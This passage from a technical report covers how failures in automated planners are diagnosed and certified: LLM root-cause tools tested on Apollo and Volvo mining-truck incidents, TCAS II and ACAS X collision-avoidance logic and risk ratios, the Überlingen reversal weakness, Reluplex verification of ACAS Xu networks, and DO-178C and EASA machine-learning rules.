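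Zheng and colleagues built HINT, a tool that uses language models to search for the cause of a failure in Apollo. It turns the recording into a timeline and a bird's-eye view of the scene, proposes which module was responsible, and checks each proposal against the recorded data. It then infers from the design documents what the suspect code should do, separately infers from the code what it does, and looks for contradictions between the two.

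HINT was tested on 63 faults deliberately inserted into the software and on 9 real bugs. It identified the right module for 8 of the 9 real bugs. From the recording alone, it ranked the right class, a unit of code, among its top five candidates for 7 of them, but first for only 2. Without the bird's-eye view and the rest of the scene description, it found the right module for only 3. When both tools were given the right module, Claude Code, a general coding tool, ranked the right class first for 57% of the inserted faults against HINT's 46%, but for only 1 of the 9 real bugs against HINT's 5. Inserted faults may be easier to spot than real ones, so results on them probably overstate how well such tools would work in an investigation.

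HINT's method suits faults, because it looks for code that contradicts its design. In the earlier example where the specification left out motorcycles between lanes, the documents and the code agreed, so HINT could find the omission only if its language model filled the gap from general knowledge. The test cases were also limited to failures that a code change could fix, because Zheng and colleagues kept a failure only if the latest version of Apollo passed the same test. HINT does not search training data or check whether an optimiser ran out of time.

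Seegers and colleagues worked with real incidents from Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Their system gives an incident to several language-model analysts, each with a different method, such as tracing the code or building a tree of possible causes. People who report incidents often suggest a cause, and the system shows that suggestion to only one analyst, because an analyst who reads it may not look for other causes. The system ranks explanations higher when several analysts reach them independently.

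They tested the system on 12 solved incidents, using the code as it was before each repair, and compared it with a single agent that had the same model and tools:

| Result among the top three explanations | Several analysts | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Right module | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Right file | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Right function | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Median cost per incident | $8.69 | $0.94 |

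With 12 incidents, a difference of two could be luck. One incident illustrates the benefit of hiding the reporter's theory. A truck stopped at a ramp edge that represented a forbidden drop-off, and in some repeated runs drove onto it. The reporter had noticed the truck briefly exceeding its speed limit and blamed the speed control. The single agent gave three explanations, all of which followed this theory and were wrong. The truck searched for undrivable ground only below a certain speed. When it briefly went too fast, the search switched off and the edge disappeared from the truck's description of the scene. The repair added a margin so that small changes in speed would not switch the search on and off. If the original design had no such margin, this was a specification insufficiency, and repairing the speed control would not have fixed it.

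Finding the right file was easier than explaining the failure. In three incidents, the system identified the right file or module, but neither of the two Volvo engineers who rated its explanations accepted one. In another incident, both engineers accepted an explanation even though the system had not identified the right code. The explanation matters more for classification, because the same line of code can be a typing error or a correct implementation of a bad requirement.

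The two engineers also disagreed with each other. One accepted an explanation in 9 of the 12 incidents and the other in only 4, although both knew how each incident had been repaired. Of two language models that rated the same explanations, one accepted explanations in the same 9 incidents as the more lenient engineer and the other in only 5. Assessors usually have to judge a developer's explanation before they know whether the repair will work, so they are likely to disagree at least as often.

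## How aviation approves collision avoidance logic that sometimes fails

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, is a simple planner that airliners have carried for more than thirty years. It monitors nearby aircraft and advises the pilots to climb or descend if one comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required it since 30 December 1993 on airliners with more than 30 passenger seats, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (2009). Its developers know that it sometimes fails to prevent a near-collision and occasionally causes one. Engineers use simulations to judge whether the logic prevents enough collisions, and a separate software standard to judge whether the code follows the logic.

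### Hand-written rules and a computed table

TCAS II exchanges radio signals with the transponders of other aircraft to find their distance and altitude. It uses hand-written rules to estimate how soon its own aircraft and another will be closest, and how much height will separate them then. If the time is short and the gap small, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend". It chooses the direction by projecting the result of each, assuming the pilot responds promptly. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one pilot climbs while the other descends.

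The rules have become complicated over time. Chludzinski (1999) describes version 7 as a revision with more than 300 separately defined changes. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested it on about two million simulated encounters, partly to find and explain areas where it performed poorly.

ACAS X, a newer system that the FAA sponsored, replaces most of these rules with a table of costs computed by optimisation. Engineers write a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and assign a cost to each undesirable outcome. A program then calculates the expected cost of every action in every situation:

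C(s, a) = c(s, a) + sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × [lowest C(s′, a′) over all actions a′]

Here s is the situation, including the height difference, the vertical speeds, the time to closest approach and the last advisory. The action a is an advisory or silence, c is its immediate cost, and P is the probability that s leads to s′ one second later. The program starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards. In flight, the onboard computer looks up the costs and selects the lowest-cost action.

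In an invented example, a near-collision carries a penalty of 1 and an advisory a penalty of 0.01, because unnecessary advisories disrupt traffic and lead pilots to distrust the system. Thirty seconds before two aircraft would meet, waiting has an expected penalty of 0.006. A climb would reduce the chance of a near-collision to 0.001, but the advisory penalty brings its total to 0.011, so the system issues no advisory. Ten seconds later, the other aircraft is still approaching. The expected penalty is now 0.05 for waiting and 0.014 for a climb, so the system advises a climb.

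Some encounters that begin like this will end in a near-collision that an earlier climb would have prevented. The software would be working as built, because the designers decided how much risk to accept before an advisory when they set the penalty for issuing one. With a penalty of 0.001, the system would have advised the climb at thirty seconds.

Checking such a table against rules of flight can still reveal mistakes. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) used a simplified model of aircraft motion to prove under what conditions an advisory will keep two aircraft apart if the pilot obeys it. They compared these conditions with a version of ACAS X then in development and found situations where its advisory did not meet them. Such a mismatch could come from a badly chosen cost, or from an encounter that had already gone too far for any advisory to guarantee separation.

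### The risk ratio

Evaluators count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, explain that at such distances only luck prevents a crash, and that engineers generally reckon one near-collision in ten would be a collision. The main measure is the risk ratio:

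risk ratio = P(near-collision with the system) / P(near-collision without it)

Simulators run each encounter with and without the system so evaluators can separate its failures into two types. Unresolved near-collisions happen in both runs, while induced ones happen only with the system. The risk ratio is the sum of the unresolved and induced parts.

Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, simulated 500,000 encounters based on nine months of US radar data. Without TCAS, about 0.31% ended in a near-collision. Scaled to a million encounters, their results for two aircraft with version 7.0 are:

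| | Unresolved | Induced | Total | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No TCAS | | | 3,100 | 100% |
| Both pilots follow the advisory | 40 | 10 | 50 | 1.6% |
| One pilot ignores it | 166 | 139 | 305 | 9.9% |

When both pilots respond, TCAS prevents about 3,060 near-collisions and causes 10 between aircraft that would otherwise have passed each other safely. Zeitlin and colleagues caution against blaming the logic for all 10, because altimeter errors can produce an induced near-collision even when TCAS increased the separation.

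The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, accepts this trade-off in its requirements. The logic must reduce the expected number of collisions to no more than 4% of the number without the system if the other aircraft also has one and its pilot responds. The limit is 32% if that pilot does not respond and 18% if the other aircraft has no such system. The standard therefore accepts collisions within these limits, much as an approved crash rate allows some road vehicle crashes.

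Whether a system meets such a limit depends partly on the simulation. Zeitlin and colleagues report that two teams tested version 7 on encounters from ICAO's model, with one pilot ignoring the advisory. Lincoln Laboratory found a risk ratio of 42.2%, and the European team found 11.0%. The teams must have set up their simulations differently, but the paper does not explain how. An assessor who receives only one of these figures should ask for the assumptions behind it.

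The risk ratio also depends on the airspace. Version 7.0's ratio against an aircraft without TCAS was about 12% in Espindle and colleagues' model of US traffic and 23% in a European model. They attribute part of the gap to level flight, which is more common in American encounters and easier for TCAS to predict, but that part is small. In the US model the ratio was 10.8% when the other aircraft flew level and 16.1% when it did not, so even an equal mix of the two would give only about 13%.

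A lower risk ratio can also come with more near-collisions. In the two models, US aircraft met another aircraft about seven times as often per flight hour as European ones. Multiplying the encounter rate, the chance of a near-collision and the risk ratio gives about 1.5 near-collisions per million flight hours in Europe and 6 in the United States, although TCAS removes a larger share of the risk there.

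### A reversal that did not come

Version 7 let two TCAS units reverse their advisories during an encounter, so that the aircraft first told to climb is then told to descend. This can help if one pilot does the opposite of what TCAS advised. According to Zeitlin and colleagues, a unit would keep its original advisory as long as it projected that the advisory would work. That projection assumed that the unit's own pilot would obey.

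In a constructed example, aircraft A and B are at the same altitude, 20 seconds from meeting, and both are descending at 25 feet per second. TCAS has told A to climb and B to descend, but A's pilot is following an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. A's unit has priority in deciding whether to reverse the advisories.

| | A's height at the meeting point | B's height | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
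| Version 7's projection: A climbs after 5 seconds | +250 ft | −500 ft | 750 ft |
| What happens without a reversal | −500 ft | −500 ft | 0 |
| After a reversal: B climbs after 5 seconds | −500 ft | +250 ft | 750 ft |

The example measures heights from the starting altitude and ignores the time an aircraft needs to change its vertical speed. A's unit projects a safe gap and keeps the advisory, although A is not climbing. Another rule blocked reversals when the aircraft were at almost the same altitude, which is when they most needed one.

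On 1 July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, a controller told the crew of a Tu-154 airliner to descend. Their TCAS advisory was to climb, but they followed the controller. The crew of a Boeing 757 freighter followed their own TCAS advisory and also descended. The planes collided, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. TCAS did not reverse the advisories, and Espindle and colleagues write that a reversal might have prompted the crews to avoid the accident.

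European analysts had already found the weakness through modelling in early 2000. It was also involved in a near-collision in Japan on 31 January 2001 that injured people on board. In the terms of ISO 21448, the weakness was a specification insufficiency. The software did what the rules required, but the rules contained a wrong assumption about pilots, and the triggering condition was a pilot who disobeyed.

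### Why the reversal problem had to be corrected

The risk ratio alone would not have required a change. When one pilot ignores the advisory, the ratio is 9.9% for version 7.0 and 9.6% for the corrected version 7.1. Both are far better than flying without TCAS and well below ICAO's 32% limit.

The stronger case for correction came from counting real events. One major European airline had two between April 2001 and May 2002, while it flew 30,190 hours a month. Zeitlin and colleagues calculate the risk in three steps:

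- Two events in about 423,000 flight hours is a rate of 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.
- The chance that such an event ends in a collision is about 4.6 × 10⁻³.
- The product is 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per flight hour, or one every four years across Europe's 12.5 million annual hours.

Certifiers commonly require that a catastrophic failure occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). The estimate is about 22 times higher. Because it is based on only two events, the 95% range for the event rate is wide, from 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. But even the lowest rate in this range gives 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ collisions per hour, still above the limit. Zeitlin and colleagues therefore called the risk unacceptable.

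ICAO's proportions apply to all encounters together, whereas this calculation covered only one known cause of collisions and compared its risk with an absolute limit. Similarly, under ISO 21448, a known scenario with unreasonable risk is unacceptable even if the total risk is low.

TCAS has to work even when pilots disobey it, because its designers know that they often do. In Lincoln Laboratory's radar monitoring around Boston, most pilots did not respond promptly and correctly, and a fairly high share moved in the wrong direction. The problem would hardly arise if everyone obeyed, and pilots could be trained to do so, but blaming them would ignore behavior that designers can foresee. The court in *Wheels*, the US recall case, reasoned the same way when it counted foreseeable overloading of trucks as part of normal operation.

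The corrected logic also had to be safer than the old logic. In version 7.1, a unit checks whether its own aircraft is following the advisory and, if not, uses the aircraft's actual vertical speed in its projections. It can also reverse an advisory when the aircraft are at nearly the same height. Changes like these can cause collisions that the old logic would have avoided, so evaluators compared the rate of near-collisions that only the new logic would prevent with the rate that only the old logic would prevent.

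If every pilot obeyed TCAS advisories, the old logic, version 7, would be slightly safer than the new one. The new logic is safer once compliance falls below about 99%, and monitoring suggested that real compliance was far lower. With realistic compliance, keeping version 7 was about seven times as risky as upgrading. In encounters simulated to reproduce the problem, the new logic cut near-collisions by 46% overall but by only 24% at the lowest altitudes. TCAS issues advisories there just 15 to 20 seconds before the closest approach, which leaves little time to detect that a pilot is disobeying. Five independent evaluations with different models supported the upgrade, so the evidence for it is strong. A manual review also found a few significant errors in the proposed logic, so the correction could have introduced faults of its own.

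Version 7.1 also corrected a second problem. Version 7.0 could issue the advisory "adjust vertical speed, adjust", and monitoring found that unexpectedly many pilots responded the wrong way, for example by climbing faster when they should have climbed more slowly. Version 7.1 changed the wording to "level off, level off". Some engineers worried that levelling off near a busy airport might bring an aircraft into conflict with a third one. Espindle and colleagues replayed Boston encounters that included third aircraft and found no additional advisories, but they could reproduce only about a quarter of the recorded events.

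Zeitlin and colleagues suggested several ways to get the new logic into aircraft, including airworthiness directives, which are binding orders to correct an unsafe condition and are aviation's nearest equivalent to a recall. The European Union chose a general requirement, Regulation 1332/2011, which made version 7.1 compulsory for new large aircraft from March 2012 and for older ones from December 2015, nearly 16 years after analysts first found the weakness. In the United States, the FAA expected the older versions to "remain operating for the foreseeable future where authorized", as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. The EU thus made operators remove a weakness that the FAA, with the same evidence, allowed to remain in service.

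### Neural networks in place of the table

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones, can also advise turns. Its table of scores covers about 120 million situations and takes more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the scores. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues studied 45 such networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Together the networks need less than 3 megabytes. Each takes the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and gives a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

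A network's errors matter only if they change the chosen advisory. Suppose the table gives a left turn a cost of 0.120 and a right turn 0.121. An error of 0.002 can reverse the order, but the two turns are almost equally good. If the costs are 0.12 and 0.60, the wrong turn would be dangerous, but choosing it would take an error of 0.48. Small errors can still matter over several seconds, because a network that alternates between left and right every second might keep the drone flying straight ahead.

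Testing cannot cover every combination of distances, angles and speeds, so Katz and colleagues used formal verification, which proves a statement for all inputs in a region. They wrote properties that a sensible network should have and built a program, Reluplex, to search for violations. Each of a network's 300 internal units outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Fixing which units output zero reduces the network to a set of linear equations, which are easy to solve, but there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. Reluplex avoids most of them by starting without fixing any unit, repairing units whose output does not match their input under this rule, and splitting a unit into its two cases only when repairs fail. It ends with either an input that violates the property or a proof that none exists.

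Four of the ten properties show the range of results:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: the network never advises "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| Large height difference: the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Undecided when time ran out |
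| Large height difference after "weak left": the network advises only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated |

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes this work as proving ten avoidance properties, but the published results include both proofs and violations. The proofs are valuable because they concern the most dangerous situations. The violations seem less serious because they involve aircraft that are far away or at very different heights, where an unnecessary turn is more likely than a collision. To classify a violation, an assessor would look up the same situation in the original table. If the table contains the same preference, the network copied it correctly, and either the table or the property is wrong. Otherwise, the network has an error.

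The proofs cover only one advisory at a time, so they do not show that a whole encounter ends safely. Reluplex also rounds numbers as it calculates, which could in principle hide a violation. A network can satisfy all ten properties and still behave badly in a situation that none of them covers.

Keeping part of the table can reduce that last risk. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) cites work on a hybrid version of ACAS Xu, which uses the network's advisory in regions where engineers have proved that it agrees well enough with the table, and uses the stored table elsewhere. The system therefore does not use the network in regions where it has a known error.

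### Errors as departures from requirements

DO-178C, the standard that regulators accept for airborne software, sets five levels of rigour according to the harm a failure could cause, but it does not require a failure rate. At the stricter levels, developers break the system's requirements down into detailed ones, write code for each, and test the code against them. They must be able to trace every requirement to its code and every piece of code back to a requirement. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, engineers also check how the software responds to equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data.

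If TCAS advises a climb when its written rules require a descent, the software has an error that the developer must deal with, even if the aircraft pass safely a mile apart. If TCAS advises the climb that its rules require and the aircraft still collide, the software is correct, and the collision is one of those the risk ratio allows for. The reversal problem was of the second kind, so perfect compliance with DO-178C could not have prevented it, and engineers had to change the requirements.

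A neural network fits this scheme badly because nobody can trace its weights to written requirements, and the same is true of a trained road planner. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told Asia-Pacific regulators that it may be hard to fully describe a trained model's behaviour by passing requirements down from the system to its parts.

DO-178C's main check for unintended functions is also much weaker for neural networks. For the most critical software, developers measure whether the tests have exercised every part of the code and every condition in its decisions, because code that the tests never reach may do something nobody asked for. In an ACAS Xu network, a few dozen well-chosen inputs might switch each of the 300 units on and off at least once. These tests would reach all the code but cover only a few dozen of about 10⁹⁰ possible on-off combinations.

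*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from aerospace, rail and car companies, separates three sources of error in a trained model. In ACAS Xu, a network too small to reproduce the table has an approximation error, and the remedy is a larger network. A network trained on examples that left out important parts of the table has an estimation error, and the remedy is more examples. A network whose training stopped at a poor solution although a better one existed has an optimisation error, and the remedy is to train it again or differently. The paper describes all three as intrinsic to machine learning, which supports treating them as insufficiencies rather than faults.

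ACAS Xu is unusually easy to check because, unlike a trained road planner, it has a table that gives the right answer for 120 million situations. A computer that checks one situation per millisecond could compare the network with the whole table in about 33 hours.

### What EASA and ED-324 ask for

EASA is writing rules for machine learning in aviation, but none was in force in early December 2026. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International is preparing a technical standard to go with the rules, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

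| Document | Purpose | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Early guidance | Published March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 3 | Adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation | Proposed in June 2026, comments closed in August |
| Proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | General requirements for trustworthy AI | Comments closed in March 2026, EASA's responses pending in September |
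| Second rule proposal | Applies the general rules to each area of aviation | Planned for 2026, still to come in September |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Detailed development process | Draft in October, publication planned for 31 December 2026 |

Both EASA's concept paper and the draft standard, ED-324, use a W-shaped process. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) explains that the first half of the W in ED-324 covers designing and validating the model, and the second half covers implementing it on the target hardware and verifying it there. The second half relies heavily on DO-178C and its hardware counterpart. TR 5469 separates a trained network from the program that runs it in much the same way.

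*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that EASA's concept paper calls for measurable bounds on generalisation, which means performing on new inputs as well as on the training examples. Developers also have to verify the model against its requirements and show that it is stable throughout its operating conditions, including rare ones. For ACAS Xu, generalisation means performance between the entries of the table. A network that agrees with the table at 99.9% of the entries still disagrees at 120,000 of them. A developer would have to show where these disagreements lie and what the network does between entries.

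A workable stability requirement for a collision avoidance system would specify where the advisory may switch from "left" to "right" and prohibit switches elsewhere. The system has to switch somewhere, and close to that boundary a tiny change in the other aircraft's position will change the advice, so no system could meet a requirement that small changes never alter the output.

EASA's 2024 paper, which the agency describes as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, lists the absence of "unintended behaviour" among its challenges. Under DO-178C, engineers look for unintended behaviour in code that has no requirement. In a neural network, it could be a small region of inputs where the advice is wrong but the surrounding advice is right, and nothing in the code would look unusual. Formal verification can find such a region if someone has written the property that it violates.

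EASA's proposed rules address the remaining uncertainty partly by limiting how developers may use AI. In Halldale's trade magazine article *Navigating the Runway*, the agency says it will initially cap how critical an AI system's function may be and won't allow a certified system to keep learning in operation. Developers would have to update models through controlled changes, define performance indicators, and monitor them in service. The cap could exclude a trained collision avoidance system for some time, depending on how EASA rates the consequences of a wrong advisory.

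The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. In the same article, it argues that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical functions and that humans must remain the sole decision-makers. Its demand for systems that investigators can examine is reasonable, and EASA's proposals include it. Its demand that only humans make decisions is harder to apply to collision avoidance. Zeitlin and colleagues found that near-collisions induced by TCAS were about 40 times more frequent when the other pilot ignored the advisory, so pilots are safest when they obey within seconds and analyse the situation later. Drones that fly the manoeuvre themselves have no pilot on board to decide. When it opened the consultation, EASA (2026) explained that its proposed Issue 3 covers operations in which the human is remote or absent.

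EUROCAE opened a draft of the technical standard for comment in August 2025, when the committee aimed to publish it in June 2026, according to slides by SAE G-34 / EUROCAE WG-114 (2025). By October 2026, the target on EUROCAE's *WG-114* page had slipped to 31 December. Once published, the standard should become an accepted way to comply with EASA's rules. Until then, developers have to agree on the evidence with regulators case by case.

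Standards for planners trained by reinforcement learning will take longer. EUROCAE lists a separate document on what ED-324 lacks for this method, with a target date of June 2027, and EASA's paper on the method is still a proposal. Aviation developers who use reinforcement learning therefore have no published standard that defines which of a planner's errors are acceptable.
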